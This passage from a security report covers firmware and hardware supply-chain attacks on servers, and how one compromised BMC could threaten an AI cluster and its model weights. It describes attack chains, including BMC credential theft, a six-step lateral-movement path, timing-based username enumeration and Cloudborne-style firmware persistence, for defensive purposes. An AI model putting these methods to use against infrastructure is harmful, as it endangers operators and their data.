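| Code-signing certificate for ordinary software | The signed program | The issuer revokes it, which may also affect genuine programs |

Boot Guard is designed so that the maker can't change the fuses, because if the maker could, an attacker might too. Matrosov and Pagani give this as the reason current devices are still vulnerable to a leak from years ago. The owner can replace the hardware or protect the flash chip by other means.

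PKfail is easier to repair. Microsoft and its partners released a tool for replacing test Platform Keys, and Matrosov and Pagani found almost no affected firmware among 2025 releases. Their finding covers only new releases, so a server that nobody has updated since 2023 may still have the leaked key.

Blocking a bad program can also take too long. In July 2024 Microsoft added several modules that could bypass Secure Boot to its version of the dbx list. The UEFI Forum, which maintained the list for everyone else, did not add them to its version. For about six months the bypass was public but still worked on machines that took their list from the Forum, including those using the main Linux firmware update service. Data centres run mostly Linux, so this delay matters more to them than to owners of Windows PCs.

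### A signed update from the vendor's own server: ShadowHammer

Between June and November 2018, attackers distributed malware through ASUS Live Update, a program that came with most ASUS computers and installs new drivers, applications and UEFI firmware. Kaspersky's *Operation ShadowHammer* (2019) found that the malicious copies were on ASUS's official update servers and had valid ASUS signatures. More than 57,000 users of Kaspersky's own software had installed a malicious copy. Kaspersky estimated that the total was possibly over a million, while CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2019-007* (2019) gives roughly 500,000.

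The attackers wanted only a few of these machines. The malware read the hardware address of each network adapter, calculated its hash and compared it with a built-in list. If an address matched, the malware downloaded a second program from the attackers' server, and otherwise it did almost nothing. Kaspersky recovered just over 600 target addresses from more than 200 samples.

Kaspersky says in its longer follow-up that the attackers probably got the signatures by copying two ASUS certificates or by using a computer on ASUS's network that had them installed. The certificates were difficult to revoke because ASUS had also used them to sign at least 3,000 genuine files. A month after Kaspersky's warning, ASUS was still signing new software with one of them.

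These were Windows PCs, not servers, and a server administrator would not normally run Live Update. But ASUS also sells AI racks, as do Gigabyte, Lenovo and Supermicro, alongside smaller machines. Whether an intruder could move from the PC side of such a company to its server firmware depends on how well the company separates the two, and customers can rarely see that.

### Infected downloads from Supermicro

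The closest known equivalent for servers concerns Supermicro's download site. The details are disputed, but three customers have confirmed some kind of incident:

| Year | What the customer said publicly | What press reports add |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Intel dealt with an "issue" in another company's software on two systems and lost no data | Malware from a Chinese group came with a Supermicro firmware update |
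| 2015 | Facebook heard from industry partners about malicious manipulation of software related to Supermicro hardware, which it used only for testing | Attackers based in China had breached Supermicro's update portal and altered network card firmware |
| 2016 | Apple found an infected driver on one Supermicro server in a lab and judged it accidental | Apple had told Supermicro that downloaded firmware compromised its development environment |

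The first report about Apple appeared in The Information in February 2017. 24/7 Wall St.'s *The Information had much of Bloomberg's Apple story 19 mos. ago* (2018) reproduces that report's account, in which Tau Leng, a senior vice president at Supermicro, said Apple had blamed firmware downloaded to certain chips. MacRumors' *Apple Cut Ties With Supplier Super Micro Computer Over Server Security Concerns* (2017) took this to mean the firmware came from a download site that Supermicro ran. Apple replied that it knew of no infected firmware on servers bought from Supermicro.

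In October 2018, Apple (2018) described an infected driver instead. A driver is a program in the operating system that lets it use a piece of hardware. It is not firmware, so Apple's two statements are compatible. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that Apple acknowledged downloading the malware from Supermicro's customer portal and gave this as its reason for dropping Supermicro. Supermicro quoted Apple's explanation in its rebuttal of Bloomberg's story, which was mainly about chips allegedly added to Supermicro's motherboards.

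*The Long Hack* (Robertson and Riley, 2021) bases its account of the Intel case on participants in a private industry presentation. Intel's statement did not name Supermicro. The article also quotes Supermicro's May 2019 disclosure to investors of "unauthorized intrusions into our network between 2011 and 2018", none of which, the company said, had a material effect on its products or business. In 2021 Supermicro called Bloomberg's wider account "a mishmash of disparate and inaccurate allegations", DCD reported.

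Apple's account is good evidence that a Supermicro customer downloaded an infected driver, but it does not show that anyone targeted Apple or that the attackers controlled the portal. Some malware copies itself into every program it finds, so a Supermicro employee with an infected PC could have uploaded the driver unknowingly. The claim that attackers deliberately targeted the portal rests mostly on Bloomberg's unnamed sources. Facebook's statement supports the claim that somebody tampered with software, but does not specify how or where.

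### An updater inside the firmware

A weakness in Gigabyte's motherboards could have let attackers compromise computers without breaching the vendor. In 2023 Eclypsium reported that the UEFI firmware of many models wrote a Windows program to the disk at start-up, and that this program downloaded and ran other software without adequate checks. An attacker who could alter the network traffic might have substituted malware, and reinstalling Windows would not have removed the updater. No attacks using this weakness are known. The program needs Windows, so it would not have run on Linux servers.

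### Whether a customer can detect a malicious signed update

A malicious update signed with the vendor's own key passes the BMC's signature check and the root of trust's check at start-up. Its hash will match the one on the vendor's website if the attacker has changed that too, and an attestation report will look correct if the vendor calculated the expected values from the malicious version. A customer who relies only on the vendor therefore has little chance of noticing the compromise.

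The ShadowHammer files differed from ASUS's normal releases, however. ASUS gave Kaspersky an archive of every Live Update release since the start of 2018, and all of them were clean and signed with other certificates. The attackers had altered a program that ASUS compiled in 2015. One user complained online in September 2018 about a "critical" update that had no name and was dated March 2015.

Independent hashes would have exposed those files. If a vendor recorded the hash of each release in a public log that nobody could alter, customers could refuse any file missing from it. The log would not help if the attacker had altered the code before the vendor built the release, because the vendor would log the malicious version's hash. Kaspersky found signs of this at three Asian companies connected with video games, where the malicious code seemed to have been compiled into the program.

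Reproducible builds address that problem. The vendor sets up its tools so that the same source code always produces the same file, and an outsider compiles the source and compares the result. A difference would reveal tampering in the vendor's build system. Malicious code in the source would appear in both copies, so somebody also has to read the source. Makers that use OpenBMC could allow such checks for the open parts of their firmware. Only an auditor with access to AMI's licensed code could check it this way.

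A staged rollout, in which the operator updates a few machines first and watches them, is good at catching updates that crash or behave strangely, but much worse at catching malware that stays quiet on most machines. ShadowHammer's roughly 600 targets were about 0.12% of CERT-EU's figure of 500,000 machines. If an attacker chose the same proportion of an operator's servers at random, a trial on 50 of them would include a target only about 6% of the time. Waiting for others to find the problem would have taken months, since Kaspersky discovered the attack in late January 2019, and a long wait leaves known flaws unpatched.

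The vendor can also protect its signing key by keeping it in a hardware security module, a device that signs files without revealing the key. Matrosov and Pagani found vendors storing private keys unencrypted or behind easily guessed passwords. An intruder who controls the build system may still be able to get the module to sign a malicious file, but cannot steal the key and use it for years. ASUS used a stricter type of certificate, with hardware requirements, for its normal releases. Kaspersky believes the ShadowHammer attackers used the older certificates because they could not reach the device that held the stricter one.

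## Hardware altered in the factory, in transit or at resale

The ShadowHammer attackers reached ASUS's customers through the company's update servers, without physical access to their computers. Other attackers alter the hardware before the owner first switches it on, by adding a component, swapping one or rewriting a flash chip. US intelligence staff have done this to network equipment, and counterfeiters do it for money. Nobody has confirmed the best-known allegation, that Chinese agents added spy chips to Supermicro's motherboards.

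### Who handles a server, and when

Many people have physical access to a server between the assembly of its motherboard and its disposal:

| Stage | Who has access | What they could change | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board assembly | The contract manufacturer's staff and its parts suppliers | An added or substituted component; the code in the flash chips | Comparing the board with the design files or an X-ray of a known good one |
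| Server and rack assembly | The ODM or integrator | Cards, drives, power supplies, firmware, keys | Comparing parts and firmware with the order |
| Transit | Carriers, warehouse staff, customs, intelligence services | Almost anything, given a few hours | Damaged seals, unexplained delays |
| Resale | Distributors and brokers | Labels, firmware, used parts sold as new | Asking the maker about the serial numbers |
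| Operation | Data centre staff, contractors, other tenants | Plugged-in devices, swapped parts | Cameras, a case-opening sensor, an unexpected restart |
| Repair | Technicians and repair depots | The whole motherboard | Comparing the returned parts with the repair record |
| Disposal | Recyclers, brokers, the next owner | Firmware and parts; they can also copy stored data | Nothing the previous owner would see |

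An attacker in a factory can alter thousands of boards but usually doesn't know who will receive each one. An attacker in transit can read the customer's name on the crate and alter only that shipment. Altering many boards also gives more people the chance to find the change, so an attacker who wants to avoid detection has good reason to prefer transit. AI racks may be an exception, because an integrator often builds them for a named customer, and an attacker there could know who will receive each rack.

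### What Bloomberg reported

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that the Chinese military had hidden tiny chips on Supermicro motherboards. Meyer (2018), in *China’s Military Reportedly Snuck Spy Chips Onto Hardware Used by U.S. Warships*, relayed the claim that the chips were added during manufacture in China and disguised as another type of component. Agents posing as government officials or Supermicro employees had allegedly bribed or pressured factory managers. According to SecurityWeek's *UK, US Security Agencies Deny Investigating Chinese Spy Chips*, the alleged operation targeted more than 30 US organisations.

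In Bloomberg's account, Amazon found the chips in 2015 while considering buying Elemental Technologies, whose video-compression servers Supermicro made. Apple supposedly found them too, and both companies contacted the FBI. The chip was said to be connected to the BMC, which would have been a sensible place for it. *Apple Calls on Bloomberg to Retract Story* (Fleishman, 2018) lists its alleged capabilities, including subverting the operating system, contacting servers run by China and stealing encryption keys.

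Bloomberg said that 17 people, all anonymous, had confirmed the manipulation of hardware and other elements of the attacks, and that it had conducted more than 100 interviews over more than a year. The article named Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security specialist, only as an expert on how such attacks work. He said afterwards that Bloomberg's scenario "didn't make sense" and closely resembled the hypothetical one he had described to the reporters. He also said, on the podcast Risky Business, that he had sent them a catalogue link to a small signal coupler and recognised that part in the article's pictures.

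A few days later, Bloomberg published a second story, about an implant in the network connector of a Supermicro server at a large US telecommunications company. This one had a named source, Yossi Appleboum, whose company Sepio Systems sells tools for detecting rogue hardware. He did not name the telecommunications company. Appleboum later told the website ServeTheHome that he disliked the focus on Supermicro because he considered the problem industry-wide.

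Bloomberg returned to the subject in February 2021 with *The Long Hack*, by the same two reporters. It contained three main allegations about Supermicro:

- In 2010 the US Defense Department found thousands of its servers sending network data to China.
- In 2014 Intel dealt with a breach that came through a Supermicro update, which is the disputed download case.
- From about 2012 the FBI monitored the communications of a small group of Supermicro workers, using warrants.

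DCD attributes the 2010 incident to "secret chips" on the motherboards. Robertson and Riley described code hidden in the chips that start the machine, which would be altered firmware. The two claims require different evidence, because altered firmware adds nothing to the board that could be photographed.

The story now cited 14 former law enforcement and intelligence officials, and several people spoke on the record about briefings they had received. One, a security executive who had worked at Cisco and Microsoft, said the US Air Force had told him about a chip that was part of the finished board's design, but he would not say which company he had worked for at the time. These people could confirm that officials gave briefings, but none of them claimed to have examined an altered board.

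Matt Tait, a security researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, called this "third- and fourth-hand sourcing" (quoted in Hackett, 2021, *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions*). Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on security, had doubted the first report, but his post *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems* (2021) relayed the second report's main claims as fact and offered no further evidence.

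### The denials

Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the 2018 report in unusual detail. Apple said it had never found malicious chips or "hardware manipulations" in any server and had never contacted the FBI about such a thing. It also disputed specific details, saying for example that data from Topsy, a search company it had bought, was on about 2,000 Supermicro servers, not 7,000. Apple said it was under no gag order.

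Amazon disputed Bloomberg's account of the security report at the centre of the story. In *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek’s Erroneous Article*, AWS security chief Steve Schmidt said Amazon had commissioned only one outside security report on Elemental before the purchase, that it found no modified chips, and that Bloomberg had never seen it. He also denied that Amazon had found such chips in a Beijing data centre or sold equipment in China to get rid of them.

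Supermicro said that it had never found a malicious chip and that no customer had reported one. It hired an investigations firm, Nardello & Co, which found no evidence for Bloomberg's claims. Because Supermicro had an interest in the result, Nardello's finding is weaker evidence than a test by an independent laboratory would be. According to DCD, Supermicro also moved manufacturing out of China because the story had worried its customers.

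Governments were more guarded. SecurityWeek's headline has the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre denying an investigation, but the statements it quotes say only that the agencies had no reason to doubt the companies. US officials went further over the following two weeks:

| Official | Position in October 2018 |
|---|---|
| Rob Joyce, National Security Agency (NSA) | "Befuddled"; had good access to intelligence and no lead to follow |
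| Kirstjen Nielsen, head of DHS | No evidence that supported the article |
| Christopher Wray, head of the FBI | Would neither confirm nor deny an investigation; "Be careful what you read" |
| Dan Coats, Director of National Intelligence | No evidence, but "not taking anything for granted" |

Joyce's comments in CyberScoop's *NSA official* are the most informative because he described a search. He said that companies had looked for the chips under pressure from their boards and that "nobody's found anything". CyberScoop's *U.S. officials say supply-chain threat is ‘very real’* covers a Senate hearing at which Nielsen and Wray spoke and Nielsen stressed that the general threat was real. Coats commented in an interview for CyberScoop's *Coats* (2018).

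Supermicro (2021) listed Wray's warning to read carefully among the officials' rebuttals, although he had declined to say whether the story was accurate. The same statement quotes the NSA as telling Bloomberg in January 2021 that it "cannot confirm that this incident—or the subsequent response actions described—ever occurred".

Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, called for a retraction, apparently the first Apple had ever publicly requested. Andy Jassy, who then ran Amazon's cloud business, did the same, as CRN's *AWS CEO Jassy* reported. Bloomberg stood by the story in 2018 and again in 2021, and never retracted it. But *The Long Hack* did not repeat the claims about Apple and Amazon, and mentioned the companies only to note that they had asked for retractions.

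### What would have settled it

Joyce asked for somebody with "first-degree knowledge" who could "hand us a board", according to AppleInsider (2018). Several other kinds of evidence would have helped almost as much:

| Evidence | What it would establish | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| An altered motherboard | That the chip exists, and what it does | None |
| A photograph or X-ray of a real chip | Where others should look for it | Illustrations only |
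| An outside report describing the chips at Elemental | That Amazon knew | Amazon says its only report found none |
| Network records of the chip's traffic | Addresses that other victims could search for | None |
| A named witness who handled a board | First-hand confirmation | People who received briefings |
| Charges against a factory manager or agent | How the chip was added | None |

More than eight years after the first report, no altered board is publicly known. The latest development at Supermicro is a criminal case about smuggling servers to China, and the published charges do not concern implants.

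The failed search is strong evidence against some versions of the story and weak evidence against others. If a fraction p of boards carries a chip and inspectors examine n boards at random, the chance that they miss every altered one is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If one board in 100 had been altered, a search of 500 boards would have a 0.7% chance of finding no altered boards, compared with 99.5% if one in 100,000 had been. These figures assume that inspectors would recognise the chip, which is less likely if it was hidden inside another component. Mass tampering that reached some 30 organisations should therefore have been found, but a few altered boards meant for one agency might not have been.

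The denials also count against the story. Companies have a motive to hide a breach, but Apple also denied the story in letters to Congress, where a knowingly false statement can be a crime. Officials might have been hiding a secret inquiry, and *The Long Hack* says the government left altered servers in place to avoid alerting China. But an official protecting such an inquiry would more likely have refused to comment, as Wray did, than said there was no evidence. Still, the claim of secrecy makes the story nearly impossible to disprove, because Bloomberg's supporters could explain any denial as an attempt to protect the inquiry.

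The 2018 account of Apple and Amazon is probably wrong in its specifics, and the broader claims of 2021 are unresolved. The FBI may well have investigated Supermicro staff, and somebody may have tampered with firmware, but an investigation shows only that officials suspected something. None of this supports the conclusion that factory tampering has never happened, or that Supermicro's boards are more dangerous than those of competitors that use the same contract manufacturers.

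### Interdiction by the NSA

The evidence for tampering in transit is much better, and it concerns the United States. In May 2014 Glenn Greenwald's book *No Place to Hide* published a June 2010 internal report by the head of an NSA department. It described how the agency intercepted servers, routers and other network devices on their way to foreign targets. Staff took the devices to a secret location, installed "beacon implants", repackaged them and sent them on. In one case the implant connected to the NSA several months later and gave it access to the customer's network.

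Photographs in the report show staff opening a box with Cisco's logo and using what the caption calls a "load station". This suggests that they wrote new firmware to the device without soldering anything, but the report does not confirm this.

An older NSA catalogue, which Der Spiegel published in December 2013, covered both methods and named particular servers. One implant, DEITYBOUNCE, altered the BIOS of Dell PowerEdge servers. An operator without technical skills could install it from a USB stick during interdiction. IRONCHEF, for an HP ProLiant server, combined altered BIOS code with an added radio device. The catalogue shows that a wealthy intelligence service thought hardware implants for ordinary servers were worth developing, but not how often the NSA used them.

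Cisco said it had not cooperated. It later offered to ship equipment for its most sensitive customers to unrelated addresses, so that an interceptor could not tell who would receive it. This makes it harder to pick out a target's shipments, but the equipment still has to travel from that address to the customer, and large AI racks are difficult to disguise.

### Tracking devices in AI servers

US authorities have also hidden trackers in shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers, Reuters reported in August 2025, citing two people with direct knowledge (*US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, carried by The Nation Thailand, 2025). The sources said the authorities did this only with selected shipments under investigation.

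A 2024 shipment of Dell servers with NVIDIA chips had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones in the packaging and inside the servers. The Citizen, which also carried the Reuters story, reports that another source had seen images and videos of resellers removing trackers from Dell and Supermicro machines. Some trackers were the size of a smartphone, according to Fortune (2025).

The case shows that somebody opened AI servers on their way to a buyer, or had the cooperation of someone who could. The people involved did not know who had installed the trackers or where along the route. The resellers who removed them had the same access and could have put something else in. The case is not evidence of spying through the hardware, because a tracker reports where a box is and the story does not describe any as connected to a server's electronics.

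### Counterfeit and diverted equipment

Counterfeiters have, for profit, made hardware changes like those described in the Supermicro story. *The Fake Cisco*, published by the Finnish security company F-Secure in 2020, examines two counterfeit Catalyst 2960-X network switches that an IT company discovered when they stopped working after a software update. One had an added circuit that exploited a timing flaw in the switch's start-up code to bypass Cisco's check for genuine software. In the other, the forgers had built an equivalent circuit into the board, which suggests that they had copied Cisco's design closely or seen its documents.

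F-Secure found no hidden access in either switch and concluded that the motive was money. The counterfeits are still the clearest public example of an added chip bypassing a signature check in equipment that a customer bought and used. The owner noticed them only because an update failed, and a more careful forger might have tested updates first.

In May 2024 a US court sentenced Onur Aksoy to six and a half years in prison for selling counterfeit Cisco devices from China and Hong Kong. According to the US Justice Department, many were older or discarded products that forgers had altered to look like newer models, sometimes adding parts to defeat Cisco's authentication. Aksoy sold the devices through at least 19 companies and many online shops, and some ended up in hospitals, schools and US military systems. Although customs officers seized about 180 of his shipments, he kept the business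 running for years.

A serial number sticker is weak proof of what is inside a server case, as the Supermicro smuggling case shows. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people, including Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, with sending NVIDIA-powered servers to China through a Southeast Asian company. According to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro employees accused of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware* (2026), workers allegedly used a hairdryer to loosen serial number stickers from real servers and moved the stickers to empty cases. Inspectors then saw thousands of dummy servers that appeared to be waiting for local customers.

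Supermicro is not a defendant. It suspended two employees and ended its relationship with a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun. Sun has pleaded guilty, while Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

The inspectors in that case were checking whether the servers were there, and a sticker would be just as unreliable for a buyer checking for tampering. Diverted machines also pass through brokers and warehouses unknown to the maker, and some may later return to the open market.

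### Two demonstrations of an added chip

Two researchers have tested how small and cheap an added chip can be. Trammell Hudson presented his version at the Chaos Communication Congress in December 2018, using a Supermicro motherboard. Monta Elkins built his the following year, for a Cisco firewall. Andy Greenberg compared them in Wired in October 2019:

| | Hudson | Elkins |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A server's BMC | A Cisco ASA 5505 firewall |
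| Added part | A programmable chip under 2.5 mm across, in place of a resistor | A chip about 5 mm across, from a $2 circuit board |
| Effect | Changed data travelling between the BMC and its flash chip | Imitated an administrator at the serial port and created an account |
| Cost | Tens of thousands of dollars for a custom chip small enough to hide | About $200, including the tools |
| Access needed | The open board and knowledge of its layout | The same |
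| Main limit | Visible wires and clips; no attempt to hide them | Depended on the firewall's password recovery feature |

The cost in Hudson's column is his estimate of what a real attacker would pay, and he thought such a chip could be far smaller than a grain of rice. Both researchers stressed that their work did not confirm Bloomberg's story. Their work shows that the attack is feasible for a skilled person with one board on a workbench. Neither tried to solve the further problems of fitting the same chip reliably on a production line, passing the factory's tests and getting data out of the victim's network unnoticed.

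Signature checks make Hudson's type of attack harder but do not rule it out. A BMC that verifies its start-up code should reject code that a chip has altered on the way from flash, although the unsigned settings region is still exposed. A chip on the same line could also supply genuine code during the check and altered code when the BMC reads it again to run it. Designers can prevent this substitution by having the BMC copy the code into its own memory, then check and run only that copy.

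### Parts that the BMC trusts because they are connected

Tampering through a replacement part may not require an added chip. The management bus that links the BMC to power supplies, network cards and other parts is often a simple type called I²C. The BMC sends a request to a part's address and accepts whatever comes back. The basic protocol does not verify that the part is genuine or that the reply came from the right one.

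A counterfeit power supply can give the BMC the model name and serial number of a genuine one. It could report a normal temperature while overheating. It might also attack the BMC's software by exploiting the missing length checks that Moore found. On boards where the BMC shares a network card's port, a card with altered firmware could record or block the BMC's traffic.

Commands on these buses can also damage hardware. In *PMFault* (2023), Zitai Chen and David Oswald studied a Supermicro motherboard whose processor voltage regulator accepted commands without authentication. Software with control of the server could send those commands through the BMC. Chen and Oswald used them to raise the voltage far beyond its normal range, which permanently destroyed Xeon processors. A malicious part connected to the same wires might be able to do the same, though they did not test this.

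AI racks have dozens of power supplies and network adapters, and over several years operators will replace some of them from whatever stock is available. Newer components can prove their identity through the SPDM protocol, but a server usually has some parts that do not support it.

### Repair, shared buildings and second-hand parts

A repair technician has a legitimate reason to open a server and often needs the BMC password. If the motherboard is faulty, the vendor normally replaces it. The new board may be refurbished and contain firmware that somebody else installed. The vendor takes the old board, along with whatever data its BMC stored. Since a BMC keeps its IPMI passwords in recoverable form, a shared password on one discarded board could give access to every server that uses it.

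In a shared data centre, locked cages or cabinets separate the tenants' machines, but the building's staff can usually enter, and many tenants pay them to swap drives or press buttons. An intruder with a few minutes could plug in a device or connect a cable to the management port. One with more time could attach equipment to the memory and attack confidential computing, which is meant to keep data secret even from the operator.

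Second-hand equipment creates risks for both buyer and seller. The buyer may receive altered firmware, such as the old AMD bootloader that Shen and Qin warned about, or BMC accounts that the previous owner forgot to delete. The seller may give away data. The security company ESET bought used routers and reported in 2023 that nine of the 16 it could assess still held the previous owners' configuration data, including details of their networks. A BMC with saved settings presents the same problem.

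The supply of used AI servers will grow as operators replace older GPUs, and the servers will attract buyers who are short of computing capacity. Reflashing every chip does not remove a component that someone has added, and few buyers have a trusted firmware image for every card and power supply.

### Whether added chips are worth preparing for

Schneier (2018), in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, doubted that China had added chips to motherboards in large numbers. He argued that somebody would already have published a photograph if it had, and that there are "easier, more effective, and less obvious ways" of putting hidden access into network equipment.

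The evidence on servers largely supports his second reason. The iLOBleed implant, forged Supermicro images and leaked signing keys can all work from a distance, cost little and leave nothing on the board for an inspector to find. The NSA's catalogue also fits, since its Dell BIOS implant needed only a USB stick even when the agency had the machine.

An added chip has advantages over malicious firmware. It survives a complete rewrite of every flash chip, does not appear in a list of firmware versions, and can work against a server whose firmware has no known flaw. As makers fix their signature checks and more owners verify firmware, the easier firmware attacks will stop working and added chips will become more attractive by comparison. An attacker who already controls a factory or a customs warehouse may find it easy to add one now.

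A company with ordinary business servers gains far more from patching BMCs and isolating the management network than from X-raying boards. An AI developer whose model weights would interest a foreign state has reason to do both, starting with the measures that also work against more common problems. Buying from authorised sellers keeps out most counterfeits and some implants. Blocking unexpected outgoing connections from the management network hampers a spy chip that relies on that network as much as it hampers malicious BMC firmware. It would do nothing against a chip with its own radio, like the device in the NSA's catalogue.

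## How one compromised server threatens a whole AI cluster

A hardware attack usually starts with a single server that has been altered, is rented or has an unpatched BMC. In an AI cluster, that server works alongside thousands of others of the same model and shares networks, administrators and often passwords with them. No publicly known attack has spread from BMC to BMC through an AI cluster. But researchers have demonstrated most of the steps separately, and in 2026 a GPU cloud's own testers found a flaw that would help an intruder move beyond a BMC.

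### From one BMC to the next

An attacker would typically go through these steps:

1. The attacker gets administrator rights on one server's operating system, by breaking in or by renting the server, or gets into its BMC directly.
2. From the operating system, the attacker takes over the BMC through the in-band channel or a firmware flaw.
3. The attacker reads the passwords and keys on the BMC.
4. The attacker uses the BMC's connection to the management network to try those passwords, or the same flaw, on other BMCs.
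5. The attacker looks on that network for the provisioning system, which installs operating systems and firmware on every server.
6. Through the other BMCs or the provisioning system, the attacker takes over more servers.

A separate management network is not enough on its own because of step 4. A BMC is connected to both its host and that network, so an intruder on the host can enter the isolated network from the inside. For a similar reason, runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* warns that the 2026 flaws may let attackers bypass network segmentation, which means dividing a network into parts that cannot reach one another. According to *The Unbearable Lightness of BMC*, people commonly assumed that even severe BMC flaws mattered little because the BMCs were on an isolated network. In Eclypsium's 2025 episode *Securing the Future of AI Infrastructure*, podcast host Paul Asadoorian said "it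 only takes one" if an operator puts all its BMCs on one management network.

NVIDIA's offensive security team has shown how the earlier steps connect. Its 18 flaws and nine working exploits were in AMI's MegaRAC, which the team was examining on one of NVIDIA's own products, according to DEF CON's *Breaking BMC* (2023). NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes a path from the login to the host's operating system:

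| Stage | Weakness | What the team gained |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | The BMC's response time gave away valid usernames; a memory error occurred before the password check | A username for password guessing, or control of the BMC with no account at all |
| Collecting credentials | The BMC kept the keys to its encrypted passwords next to the passwords | Every account on that BMC |
| Extending control | A logged-in user could change the memory of a running service | A hidden feature for downloading files, and through it the BMC's system files |
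| Reaching the host | The BMC could operate the host's console and write to its flash chip | A command line on the host without a password; the ability to turn off Secure Boot |

The timing weakness undermines Moore's advice to give every device a unique username. An eight-character name of lower-case letters and digits has 36⁸ possibilities, or about 2.8 trillion. If the response time shows how many opening characters of a guess are right, an attacker needs at most 8 × 36 = 288 guesses, plus repeats to average out random delays.

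The firmware also lacked protections that ordinary operating systems have had for years, such as loading programs at unpredictable addresses, so the memory error was easy to exploit. The host's disk was unencrypted and held old firmware update files, which the team used to study the BMC further.

NVIDIA warns that one compromised BMC can give access to an entire fleet, but the attack it describes reaches only one server's host. The intruder can repeat the attack on other servers that have the same password or the same unpatched firmware. The stolen accounts are of little use elsewhere if every BMC has its own password and accepts connections only from a few administrators' machines. AMI has since patched the flaws, and NVIDIA published its own CVE numbers for them so that its customers could act sooner.

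### Two flaws found in 2026

CoreWeave, which rents out GPU servers, has a red team that attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses. The team and Hoang Bui, also of CoreWeave, found a flaw in the firmware of Supermicro's BMCs that let a BMC administrator run commands by putting them in the email alert settings. Supermicro rated the flaw's severity 7.2 out of 10, listed 23 affected boards and said it knew of no malicious use.

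The flaw lets an attacker with BMC administrator access, who can already control the host, also run their own programs on the BMC, which the normal menus do not allow. Those programs could search the management network or stay hidden on the controller. If a bare-metal provider had left the in-band channel open, a customer could create an administrator account from the host and then use the flaw to attack the provider's network.

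Supermicro's notice labels the flaw CVE-2025-12006, which is the number of one of the forged-image flaws Binarly reported. The correct number is CVE-2026-3820, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-3820*. An owner who had already dealt with CVE-2025-12006 could easily conclude there was nothing more to install.

The second flaw was in Ironic, a provisioning system in the open-source cloud software OpenStack. Ironic installs operating systems on physical servers and holds the login details for their BMCs. OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026), an advisory of 8 July, says that a user with permission to deploy a server directly through Ironic could include raw IPMI commands in the deployment, and Ironic would pass them to that server's BMC. Ironic limited one route for such commands to system administrators but left others open, including the routines for cleaning and servicing a machine. Dmitry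 Tantsur of Red Hat and Tuomo Tanskanen of Ericsson found the flaw, CVE-2026-54423.

Closing the in-band channel would not have helped, because Ironic sends its commands over the management network with the operator's credentials, so the BMC could not have distinguished a customer's command from the operator's. The patches block raw commands in some provisioning methods. OpenStack advises operators who rely on those commands to check, before applying the patches, that they will not break existing procedures.

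Provisioning systems would be valuable targets even without this flaw, because an intruder who controls one could install altered software on every server it manages without exploiting each BMC separately.

### Eighteen identical trays

Nearly 29% of the BMCs that Moore surveyed inside corporate networks had at least one critical vulnerability, according to TechSpot. If we treat that share as the chance that a BMC is exploitable, it matters that the machines in a cluster are identical, because a vulnerability in one BMC is probably present in the others.

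Consider the 18 compute trays of one NVL72 rack, and count only their main BMCs. If flaws occurred independently, so that each BMC had its own 29% chance of being exploitable, the chance of at least one exploitable BMC in the rack would be

1 − (1 − 0.29)¹⁸ = 1 − 0.71¹⁸ ≈ 99.8%

But if all 18 trays run the same firmware with the same settings, either all of them are exploitable or none is:

| | Independent flaws | Identical firmware |
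|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one BMC is exploitable | 99.8% | 29% |
| Chance that all 18 are | About 1 in 5 billion | 29% |
| Average number exploitable | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The average is the same either way, but a mix of different machines helps a thief who needs only one way in, while identical machines help a saboteur who wants to stop the whole rack. Identical machines are also easier to repair, since one tested update fixes them all.

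A real rack falls between these two cases. A GB200 rack has four kinds of management controller, one each for the compute trays, DPUs, switch trays and power shelves. If each kind independently had a 29% chance of being exploitable, the chance of at least one exploitable kind would be 1 − 0.71⁴, or about 75%. The chance would be the same for a cluster of 1,000 such racks, but a single exploitable kind would mean at least 8,000 exploitable controllers.

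The 29% figure comes from corporate networks, and the share for AI clusters is unknown. It might be lower, because AI servers are newer than many corporate machines. But TechSpot lists NVIDIA systems derived from OpenBMC among those affected by Moore's login flaws, so new equipment is not necessarily safe.

### What else the machines share

AI clusters also have more connections between machines than ordinary server rooms do. InfoQ notes that shared management and orchestration networks connect thousands of servers in a GPU cloud. Orchestration software decides which jobs run on which machines, so an intruder who reaches it may not need to compromise any more BMCs. Training traffic has its own fast network, on which servers often write directly into one another's memory. Operators design this network for speed and tend to place few checks between machines working on the same job.

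An AI company that serves a popular model runs many copies of it, and each copy needs the full weights in the memory of one or more servers. An intruder who controls the operating system of those servers can read the weights from the GPUs the same way the company's own software does. Reading them through the BMC without touching the operating system would be harder. The DMA attacks on HPE and Dell servers reached the host's main memory, but the researchers did not claim to reach GPU memory.

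The cluster also depends on power and cooling equipment, which a server team may not treat as computers that need patches. runZero's list of affected products includes power devices from Raritan, which makes the remotely controlled power strips that many racks use. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a study by the security consultancy Gladstone AI, singles out programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small industrial computers that run power and cooling systems, as an attack route that operators tend to overlook. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, adds that attackers could tamper with cables, cooling or power systems before installation.

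### Cloudborne and the next customer

An attacker who rents a whole server gets legitimate administrator rights on hardware that later goes to another customer. Eclypsium tested this in 2018 on SoftLayer, IBM's bare-metal service, and named the weakness Cloudborne.

The researchers rented a Supermicro server that had the latest available BMC firmware. They recorded its serial numbers, changed a single bit in a comment in the firmware, and installed the altered version. They then added a BMC account with administrator rights and returned the server. Using another account, they kept renting machines until they got the same one back, which was easier because they had picked a data centre with few servers of that type.

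| What they left or noted | After IBM had reclaimed the server |
|---|---|
| The extra BMC account | Gone |
| The altered firmware | Still there |
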